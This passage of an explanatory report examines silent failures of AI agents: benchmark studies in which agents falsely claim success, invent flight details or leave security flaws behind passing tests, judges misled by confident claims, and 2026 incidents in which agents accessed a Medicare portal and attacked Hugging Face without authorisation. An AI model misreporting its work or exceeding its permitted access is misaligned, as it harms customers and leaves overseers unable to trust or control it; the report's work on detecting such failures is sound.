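- invented or misreported data
- disregard of the customer's stated wishes
- questions left unanswered

Between 27 per cent (GPT-5) and 78 per cent (Mistral-Large-3) of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one violation. Mistral-Large-3, for example, miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. The database can be correct at the end of such a run even though the customer expects the wrong amount of money.

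Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes". These runs don't overlap with Advani's "false successes", which all ended in the wrong state. The two rates can't be added because the studies used different models and benchmark versions.

The 27 to 78 per cent range includes both minor and serious violations, since a slightly misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised cancellation does. Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. Some runs passed by accident because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action. Applying the result to a deployed agent requires knowing how strict its rules are and which violations matter to the company.

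### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually test an agent's code by running it, which can miss security flaws. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. They looked for code that ran and passed the available functional tests but contained a security flaw. Automatic tools flagged 252 candidates among 1,030 valid runs, and a manual review confirmed 170.

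In one task, the original code built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection in this way. In 36 it had added one that was too weak, and in 52 it had introduced a new flaw.

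The proportion here, 16.5 per cent (170 of 1,030), is not an estimate of how often coding agents write insecure code, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find varied examples of failure. In the last round, they looked specifically for patterns that had been rare until then. They also used only one model, which is now old.

On 26 tasks in the study, at least three of the seven frameworks left the same type of security weakness, and these cases make up 107 of the 170. The frameworks were organised differently, but they shared a model and had nearly the same prompts, so a second framework would have been a poor check on the first.

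Some of the frameworks included a reviewer, another instance of the same model instructed to check the work. Bai and colleagues report that these reviewers rarely flagged the confirmed flaws. But the study collected flaws from finished code, so it would have missed any that a reviewer caught and had repaired. The finding therefore doesn't show what share of all flaws the reviewers caught.

### Can another language model spot a false success?

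Operators often ask a second language model, called a judge, to read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on about 200 tau2-bench runs, of which roughly half were false successes and the rest genuine.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

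Across all the instructions Advani tried, the highest score by any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. Telling the judge to work through a checklist didn't help, nor did using models that reason at length. Even when the judge received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, the best score was 0.63.

Advani attributes this to judges taking confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs where the agent claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs where it admitted failure. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because judges should treat an admission of failure as a good sign that the agent failed. Removing the last message also improved the judges' scores by less than 0.08, and one judge did slightly worse without it. Confident language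 is probably part of the problem, but judges still missed most of the difference between successful and failed runs when they couldn't see the final claim.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes other ways in which judges accept failed runs, here by agents that operate a phone. The final screen may resemble the right one, or the agent may have done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date. Judges also rejected successful runs when the change left no visible trace, as when an agent deleted an item from a database. A judge that sees only screenshots can't confirm such a deletion.

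On AppWorld, Advani reports an even lower best AUROC of 0.54, but that result doesn't show that judges fail. Judges rated whether the agent had completed the task, and the test compared their ratings of false successes with their ratings of honest failures. The correct answer was "no" for every run, so a perfect judge would have rated both groups the same, which produces an AUROC of 0.5.

The judge that Cao and colleagues used, GPT-5, appears more reliable. It received the company's rules and the correct solution along with each transcript. People who checked a random sample of 150 of its findings confirmed 89 per cent, and a check of all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks confirmed about 94 per cent. These checks covered only violations that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. The questions were also narrower. The judge can tell whether an agent misquoted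 a rule by comparing two passages of text, whereas the success of a refund depends on what happened in the database. In a live case, a company also has no correct solution to give the judge.

### Word counts as a warning sign

A much simpler method did better in Advani's study. A classifier counts words and word pairs in the agent's last message, gives less weight to those that appear in most messages, and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to go with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, about the same as a neural network with 184 million parameters.

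The labels came from phrases in the last message, so the classifier may simply have relearned Advani's phrase lists. To test this, Advani trained a version on everything except the last message. It scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the last message alone, so the rest of the conversation contains much of the same information. But both scores are close to the 0.94 the classifier scored when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. It may have partly learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

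Advani also reports 0.95 on AppWorld for a classifier that counted the agent's calls to the apps instead of words. Like the judges' score there, this figure is limited because the classifier only had to tell false successes from honest failures, which an operator can do by reading the status field. It didn't have to find the false reports among all the reports of success, as a monitor must.

The tau2-bench classifier transfers well to new models but poorly to new kinds of work. When Advani left one model family out of training and tested on it, AUROC averaged 0.91. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, little better than the best judge. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83, but made a version based on decision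 trees worse. A company would therefore have to find and label its own false successes before using such a classifier, and repeat the work when the agent's tasks changed.

This classifier can only flag runs for review, whereas one that screens for dangerous commands can block them before they run. If reviewers read the tenth of runs ranked most suspicious, they see 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of the runs they read are false alarms. A random tenth would contain only about 10 per cent of the false successes. In a batch operation, reviewers could therefore find many more false successes with the same number of reviews, provided that the fault resembles those in the training data.

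Advani compares the classifier's 72 per cent with 13 per cent for the best judge, but the two were tested on sets of runs with different shares of false successes. The published figures imply that the share was about 7 per cent in the classifier's test and about 45 per cent in the judge's. At 45 per cent, even a perfect judge that flags one run in ten can find only about 22 per cent of the false successes. AUROC scores don't depend on this share, so they give a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher.

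### When a tool returns a wrong value

An agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into agents' tools to test how often the agents noticed. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each faulty trial had one fault, which occurred once. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the tool seemed to work but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list missing an entry.

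A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in 86 per cent of 92 trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and in 58.8 per cent of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded.

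The last figure means 58.8 per cent overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value. If they voice a groundless suspicion in about 27 per cent of cases whatever the tool returns, they recognised the fault in only about 44 per cent of trials. Some of the misses may have been unavoidable, because an agent with nothing to compare a number against can't tell that it is 20 per cent too high. The method also counts a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

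Kraishan added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The instruction made no difference to fault detection in the two models tested with it. Models that reason at length noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts, although they changed their next action more often. The two groups reached the right final state about equally often.

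Wrong values also had little effect on the final state. Agents that read a wrong value reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent agreement between two fault-free runs. The fault changed only what the agent read, so an agent could give a customer the wrong account balance and still leave every record correct. A monitor that compares final states would not detect that error.

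Kraishan's percentages describe how agents react once a fault occurs. They don't show how often the tools of a deployed agent return wrong values.

### What warnings change

For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data. Eleven of the APIs failed to report an error for at least one kind of mistake. Ten ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and returned the count for the unfiltered collection. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. The researchers chose the mistakes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often agents make them.

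To test how agents respond, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 artificial records with planted faults. The agent has to count the records that meet two or three conditions, such as tumour samples that passed quality control. The catalogue returns only a number, and a fault gives the same wrong number each time the agent repeats the request. Seven openly available models gave a wrong count in 74.0 per cent of the faulty runs.

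The harness can find the fault by making extra requests, though not from the number alone. Suppose the catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. The two counts must add up to 120. If the API ignores the quality-control condition, it returns 120 for both groups, and the sum of 240 shows that something is wrong.

Dip and colleagues compared different responses to a failed check. The table gives averages over the seven models.

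| Response when the check fails | Wrong answers in faulty runs | Correct answers in fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The harness warns the agent, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed little. In two in five wrong answers, the agent mentioned the warning and gave the number anyway. When the prompt allowed agents to say that the count could not be determined, wrong answers fell from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent. Agents had apparently treated a number as the only acceptable answer. With a general prompt to be cautious but no check, 73.3 per cent of answers were wrong.

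With permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from zero to 59 per cent, depending on the model. Withholding the count reduced it to at most 4 per cent on any model. Withholding is an automatic checkpoint: the harness removes the suspect number and rejects any answer that hasn't passed the check, so the result no longer depends on how a model responds to a warning.

A checkpoint still needs good evidence. When Dip and colleagues let a language-model judge block results without seeing the extra requests, 70.8 per cent of answers were wrong. When the judge saw the requests but could only advise, 71.2 per cent were wrong. When it could both see the requests and block results, 6.1 per cent were wrong.

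Newer models also varied in their response to warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong counts in faulty runs fell from 89.4 per cent without protection to 11.3 per cent with a warning, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0 to 63.2 per cent. An operator who relied on warnings would have to retest them after every model change. Withholding the count kept the rate of wrong counts at or below 1.4 per cent for all three GPT-5.6 models tested.

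With this protection, agents in the faulty runs mostly answered that they could not determine the count, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. If a quarter of all runs were faulty, agents with the protection would answer 67 per cent of questions and get 3.3 per cent of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90 per cent and get 24.6 per cent of those wrong. The protection works less well on faults it wasn't designed for. On six new types, it cut wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, because some of the faults gave numbers that added up.

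The researchers also let the harness repair the count itself. On the new faults, it produced 49 wrong counts that it marked as verified. A user would have had less reason to doubt these than the original errors.

In a separate test on nine of the real APIs, the agents worked from documentation in which one filter name was wrong. Unprotected agents gave a wrong count in 89.8 per cent of runs. The most useful protection was a simple rule that rejected any request with a parameter missing from the API's published list. With this rule, wrong answers fell to 21.0 per cent and correct ones rose from 3.5 to 70.8 per cent. The rejection made the error visible, and most agents could then find the right filter. Because the documentation was wrong in every run, the 89.8 per cent figure does not measure how often real agents get wrong counts.

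### Checking the claim against the records

When an agent acts on the world, a program can check the agent's report by looking up whether the action took place. If the agent reports refunding a customer $686, the program can search the payment system for a refund of that amount to that customer. Advani recommends such checks for high-stakes work and would use the word-count classifier only to choose which runs to review.

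The benchmarks can do this thoroughly because their designers know the correct final state of every task. A company knows only what the customer asked for and what the agent claims to have done. A search of the payment system will show whether a refund the agent claimed to make went through, but not whether the customer was entitled to it. To check that, the program also needs the refund rules in a form it can apply. Neither check would catch an agent that told the customer something false about the rules, as many did in Cao and colleagues' study.

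The program also needs a source of information that isn't affected by the same fault. If it queries the API that gave the agent a wrong answer, it may get the same answer. One fault that Dip and colleagues designed returns false but consistent replies to every request, and it passes all their checks on counts. A bank statement would be a better check on a refund than the tool the agent used to issue it.

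An automatic lookup takes few resources, so it can check every action instead of a sample. Its catch rate may be close to 1 for the faults it can detect, in which case the first wrong action would raise an alert. It catches no other faults, like the invoice reviewer with the outdated tax table.

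## How long do silent failures last in live agent systems, and who finds them?

Benchmarks can't show how long a fault lasts when nobody has the correct result to compare against, because benchmark runs are short and a program checks each result as soon as the run ends. Measuring this requires running an agent for weeks and recording when each silent failure began and how it was discovered. Wu did this with his own personal-assistant system and reported the results in June 2026.

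The assistant has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. It exchanges messages with its user over WhatsApp and Discord, searches a collection of about 1,100 notes and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a digest every evening. By the end of the study, Wu had protected it with 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which an audit program runs every day to verify rules the whole system should follow.

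Wu counted 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June that affected the live system, had a silent phase and ended with a full written analysis. He reports silent phases of 13 hours to 60 days. An agent that sent 50 wrong invoices a day, as in the earlier calculation, would send about 27 in 13 hours and 3,000 in 60 days. Several of Wu's jobs run only once a day or once a week, so the same delays produced far fewer wrong results in his system.

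### Five classes of failure

Wu sorted the incidents by the mechanism that hid the error, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated parts of the system.

| Class | Incidents | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1 | Code that works on the development machine behaves differently on the live one | A chat app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters, which changed what the user saw |
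| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Code relies on a file location or input format that the live system doesn't have | A program read the model's answers by line number, so when the model left out a line, a separator ended up as a message's title |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | One part of the system drops an error or strips out its cause | A digest failed for two days with the message "Bad Gateway", when the cause was a used-up free quota |
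| Fabrication | 4 | Faulty input turns into confident false output | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Omissions and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Somebody skips a step in deployment, or a diagnostic tool fails and its output looks normal | A new job passed its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failed digest did raise an alert, so it wasn't strictly silent. Wu includes it because the alert contained nothing a person could act on. He says others might classify two or three of the incidents differently.

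Most of the 22 incidents arose in ordinary software around the language model. Even one of the four fabrications came from a script, not the model. When a call to the model failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded in a status file that the model had written the review. It looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

### From a malformed character to a false report

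The digest about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", mentioned earlier, began with a text-encoding error:

1. A nightly job collected material from about 290 notes and sent it to a language model in parts. One text, copied from the web, contained a malformed character.
2. The program that packed the text into a request failed at that character, so the request broke off in the middle.
3. The component that received the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". (JSON is the format of the request.)
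4. A logging function wrote this message to standard output, the channel on which a program delivers its results. The script that had called the program saved everything on that channel as the model's findings.
5. A second call to a language model passed on these "findings" with an instruction to look for connections between different fields. The model turned them into the analysis that the user received.

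The error message in step 3 was accurate, and a person who read it could have started looking for the bad character. But step 4 put the message where the next program expected data. Wu later added several protections, including stricter instructions to the model. He considers the decisive one to be a small change that sends log messages to a separate channel for diagnostics, so they can't end up among the findings.

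Checks of the digest's delivery time, length and format would all have passed. A rule rejecting any stored finding that contained "HTTP Error" would have stopped the failure, but somebody would have had to foresee that error messages could be stored as findings.

Some fabrications are easier to notice. In another incident, the system stored a technical alert in the chat history. The user asked an unrelated question about software architecture 36 minutes later, and the model generated a reply with instructions to change his Mac's security settings. The reply was off topic, whereas an article about a technology company looks normal in a news digest.

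### How long the failures lasted

According to Wu, errors in the code were usually short-lived because a test or the next run exposed them. Failures went unnoticed for long periods where no test ran, such as in the Mac's security settings or the monitoring programs. One monitoring program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive failed because the program had no permission to write there. Wu ruled out six explanations over several weeks before he found in the Mac's log that the operating system was blocking scheduled programs from the drive. It had also blocked his diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

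The 60 days include time spent on diagnosis as well as detection, though. Wu elsewhere calls the same period an investigation, and anyone testing explanations for a failed backup already knows that it has failed. He also says that finding a silent failure takes 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. If he counted weeks of diagnosis as silence in other cases too, that ratio is too high.

In the 13-hour case, the agent had finished a task and written "task complete" in a file, accidentally using a filename that the surrounding software reserves for control instructions. Any text in that file made the model answer with a fixed code word, which another component removed from outgoing messages. As a result, the user got no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

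Wu also describes a failure shorter than thirteen hours, a nine-hour outage of the component that handles all messages. Three alarms should have reported it. A setting for quiet hours suppressed the first, the second only wrote a warning to a log, and the third came from a restart program that reported success without checking whether the restart had worked.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar delay in another live system, this one multi-agent. On the 47th day of normal operation, one agent failed to pass necessary information to another. The task finished with slightly worse output, and the operator noticed the failure three cycles later, after the error had spread to other agents. The paper reports that such failures occurred regularly across more than 100,000 agent interactions, but this is the operators' own account, which no outsider has confirmed.

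### Who noticed

About 70 per cent of Wu's incidents were discovered by someone reading the output, typically because a digest seemed shallow or the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The 70 per cent is an estimate, since Wu describes his shares as qualitative and rates the other means of discovery only in words such as "high" or "rising".

Unit tests found almost none of the incidents, largely because of how Wu selected the incidents. A fault caught by a test before reaching the live system never becomes a silent incident, so the study can't show what share of all faults the tests caught. It shows only that at least 22 silent failures occurred despite thousands of passing tests.

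Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, without writing any code. His automatic daily observer, a language model, has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it has also had faults. For example, it saw only part of a text and wrongly reported that the text had been cut short.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the daily audit, as it stood before each one, could have prevented it. He found that the audit could not have fully prevented any of them but could have given a partial warning of two. The lack of fully preventable incidents is less surprising because Wu included only silent ones.

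In 12 of the 15 incidents, the audit missed the cause because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem, so running the same audit more often would not have helped. Wu added new checks after each incident, and he judged that in 13 of the 15 cases they would at least half block the same kind of failure from recurring. This kind of audit therefore mostly guards against failures that have already happened once.

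Fixing an error only where it appeared gave little protection. Wu fixed a script that used a piece of software without loading it first. Two days later, an automatic editing tool put the same mistake into eight other scripts. A safety feature kept those scripts running by skipping the faulty part, a new validation step, and all the tests still passed.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites further evidence that standard metrics miss silent failures. Pandey studied seven kinds of failure in agent systems and found that no standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of the output fell by a factor of 6.5.

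### Checks that ran empty code

For months, some of Wu's governance checks could not have found anything. The audit program read each check's code from a field with a particular name, but 67 checks, about 8 per cent of the final total of 827, had their code in a field with a different name. For these, the program ran an empty instruction, which caused no error, so the audit recorded a pass.

An earlier fault in the same audit had a similar effect. The summary counted checks that reported a violation but not checks that crashed, and then listed all the rules as holding.

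A check that can't fail catches no errors, but it passes every day, just like a working check in a healthy system. More passes don't help tell the two apart, so somebody has to test the check on a case known to be wrong.

Before Wu relies on a new check, he deliberately breaks the rule it should enforce, confirms that the check reports the violation, and then undoes the change. He calls this sabotage validation. He discovered the 67 empty checks when he tried it on a new rule and the check reported nothing. The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and always found it, because the phrase appeared in the check itself.

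An operator could test the invoicing agent's automatic check by submitting an invoice with a known wrong tax rate and seeing whether the check blocks it. The operator should use a copy of the system, or a point before anything is sent, so that the test invoice can't reach a customer if the check fails. It also makes sense to repeat the test after software changes, since renaming one field can disable a check.

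A deliberate fault shows only that the check can detect that fault. Wu also staged 16 disruptions of the whole system, of which 10 repeated known incidents and 6 tested suspected weak points. His checks caught all 16 only after he had added more checks in response to the first attempts. Neither exercise could include a failure that nobody had imagined, and 12 of the 15 audited incidents were failures of that kind.

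### How far the findings apply

Wu's study covers one system on one computer over eight weeks. He designed, operates and uses the system, so he knows what a good digest looks like and sees everything it sends him. He says the 70 per cent may reflect an unusually attentive operator, and he doesn't claim that his frequencies apply elsewhere. A company's customer, by contrast, sees only one invoice, may not know the correct amount and can't tell that hundreds of other invoices have the same error.

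The study's durations probably underestimate how long silent failures generally last, because it includes only those that somebody eventually found. Any that were still hidden when the study ended are missing, and these may be the longest.

Wu classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had also helped him build the system and its protections. No independent raters checked their work. Claude also co-wrote the incident analyses and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Others can check the dates and numbers of tests in the project's public files, but whether an audit "could have" prevented an incident is the judgement of the system's own builders.

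### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Several widely reported events from 2026 also have known dates, which show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed at large organisations. These events involved unauthorised actions by agents, so they aren't evidence of how long routine errors last, such as a misread refund rule.

In March, an agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without permission. An employee followed the advice, and sensitive data became accessible to unauthorised staff. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A person carried out the harmful step, so approval by a person didn't prevent it.

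In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The agency's security staff first saw the email the next day.

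In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the two companies first communicated about it on or around 20 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools.

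| Event | Began | Who learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure at Meta | March | Meta | About 2 hours |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) | OpenAI, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| | | Services Australia, on 11 September | 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | At most 5 days |
| | | OpenAI, by about 20 July | About 9 days |

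The two-hour figure covers the whole exposure, so it may include the time Meta took to close the access. The other delays run only until somebody learned of the event.

The organisation running the agent wasn't always the first to know. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, but OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal breach before the Australian government did. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

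OpenAI found the June Medicare incident only through an extensive review of its models' activity, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains. Without that attack, the incident might have stayed hidden for longer. Routine errors can also go unnoticed until another fault prompts a review, so when an operator discovers one fault, it is worth searching the old records for others.

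*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the July attack. In September, an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses on 13 May, 59 days before the intrusion began. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, OpenAI responded that it had disclosed the May event, but researchers said the activity appeared to go beyond what the company had described. Wu saw the same pattern on a much smaller scale, counting at least 28 occasions when his system contained a sign of an error but no person received it in a form they could use.

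A more everyday case came to light in October. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. A monitor that counted only completed arrangements would have recorded this as a success.

An operator can search for past errors only if the records still exist. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that it would be impractical for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool use, and that other companies hold some of the data. They recommend recording less detail overall and monitoring high-stakes agents more closely. This saves money, but the bank won't have the unlogged details if someone discovers a fault months later. For an agent that sends invoices, it would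 make sense to record at least each invoice and the tax rule applied, so that the company can find every affected customer.

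## What happened when earlier automated systems failed silently?

Investigators have examined the records of several automated systems that failed before language-model agents existed. Three cases, one at a US broker and two at government agencies, left enough evidence to show what the fault was, who could have caught it and how long it ran.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made millions of trades that no customer had asked for, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the morning's events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

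The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would never stop by itself if it ran.

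In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on, and Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no procedure required it. Installing the code in stages probably tested little, because the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August.

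That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

Knight could have found the problem before the market opened. Between 8:01 and 9:30, a separate group of early orders triggered 97 automatic emails to staff containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

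Detection delay accounts for only part of the 45 minutes. Senior staff saw at the opening that one of Knight's accounts was filling with an unusually large number of shares. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In the earlier invoice example, the operator stops the agent as soon as a reviewer recognises an error. Knight had no rule for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so the damage continued after people had noticed the problem.

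One attempted repair made things worse. Technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, so Power Peg processed the orders on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have exposed the fault even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed, because any fault that multiplies orders creates a mismatch between the two.

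Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Wu similarly repaired one script but left eight others open to the same mistake.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Bridge Michigan, a news organisation, reports that the system's designers intended it to work without human oversight. MiDAS wrongly flagged about 40,000 people with valid claims, and many had to pay money back.

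Claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* described how the system could lead to a finding of fraud. If an employer's records differed from a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and treated not replying within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, so the agency could record someone as having committed fraud without that person knowing about the questionnaire.

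The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. By then claimants had sued it in federal court. According to Michigan Public (2016), a state review found that 93 per cent of the automatic fraud findings it examined were wrong. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, then called for a review of all the automatic findings from that period.

The agency widened its review. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those reviewed that year. It expected to finish by the end of July 2017, nearly four years after the first findings.

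*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Robert Charette's 2018 article in IEEE Spectrum, gives the final figures and separates findings the computer made alone from those in which staff had some part.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer and staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The rate for the computer alone is lower than the 93 per cent reported in 2016 because the final review covered more cases. A reversal means the evidence didn't support fraud, which requires intent, so some of these claimants may still have received too much money by mistake.

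Human review may not explain why the error rate was half as high, because nobody assigned the cases to staff at random. If staff mostly handled claimants who had answered the questionnaire, for example, they had more evidence, and the mix of guilty and innocent people may already have been different. "Some part" could also mean little more than confirming what the screen showed, because staff lacked time or had approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up.

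The figures don't give the staff's catch rate either, because they cover only the accusations that went ahead and leave out the innocent people whom staff cleared. The catch rate depends on how many of the people the computer passed to staff were innocent. Suppose 85 of every 100 were innocent, as among the automatic findings, and staff never cleared a guilty person. For 44 per cent of the remaining findings to be wrong, staff must have cleared about 73 of the 85, a catch rate of 86 per cent. If only 60 were innocent, the catch rate would be 48 per cent. If 44 were innocent, staff need not have cleared anyone.

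The Michigan figures therefore can't be used to tell whether the reviewers were very good or useless. Involving staff was not enough to make the findings reliable, since more than four in ten were still wrong. To measure the benefit of review, the agency would have had to process similar cases with and without it and record the accusations that staff rejected.

According to Bridge Michigan, the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022.

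### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayments from welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, published its findings on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the whole year. Robodebt spread this figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person didn't supply evidence to explain it, the system treated the difference as under-reported income and raised a debt.

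In a hypothetical case, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then has no work for 13 fortnights, during which she claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Under simplified rates, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

1. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,000, or A$13,000.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$500 each.
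3. The system assumes that she earned A$500 in every fortnight in which she reported nothing, so her benefit should have been A$175 lower.
4. Over 13 fortnights, this makes a debt of A$2,275.

She owes nothing. At the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the demand would come to about A$2,500.

The arithmetic is correct for someone who earns the same amount all year, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found no errors. The errors affected people with irregular earnings. An expert report for the Royal Commission, summarised by its author on the Austaxpolicy blog, names students in particular, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

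#### The checks the scheme removed

The Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

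Robodebt treated the discrepancy alone as sufficient grounds for a debt. The first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. The share of cases reviewed fell almost to zero. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

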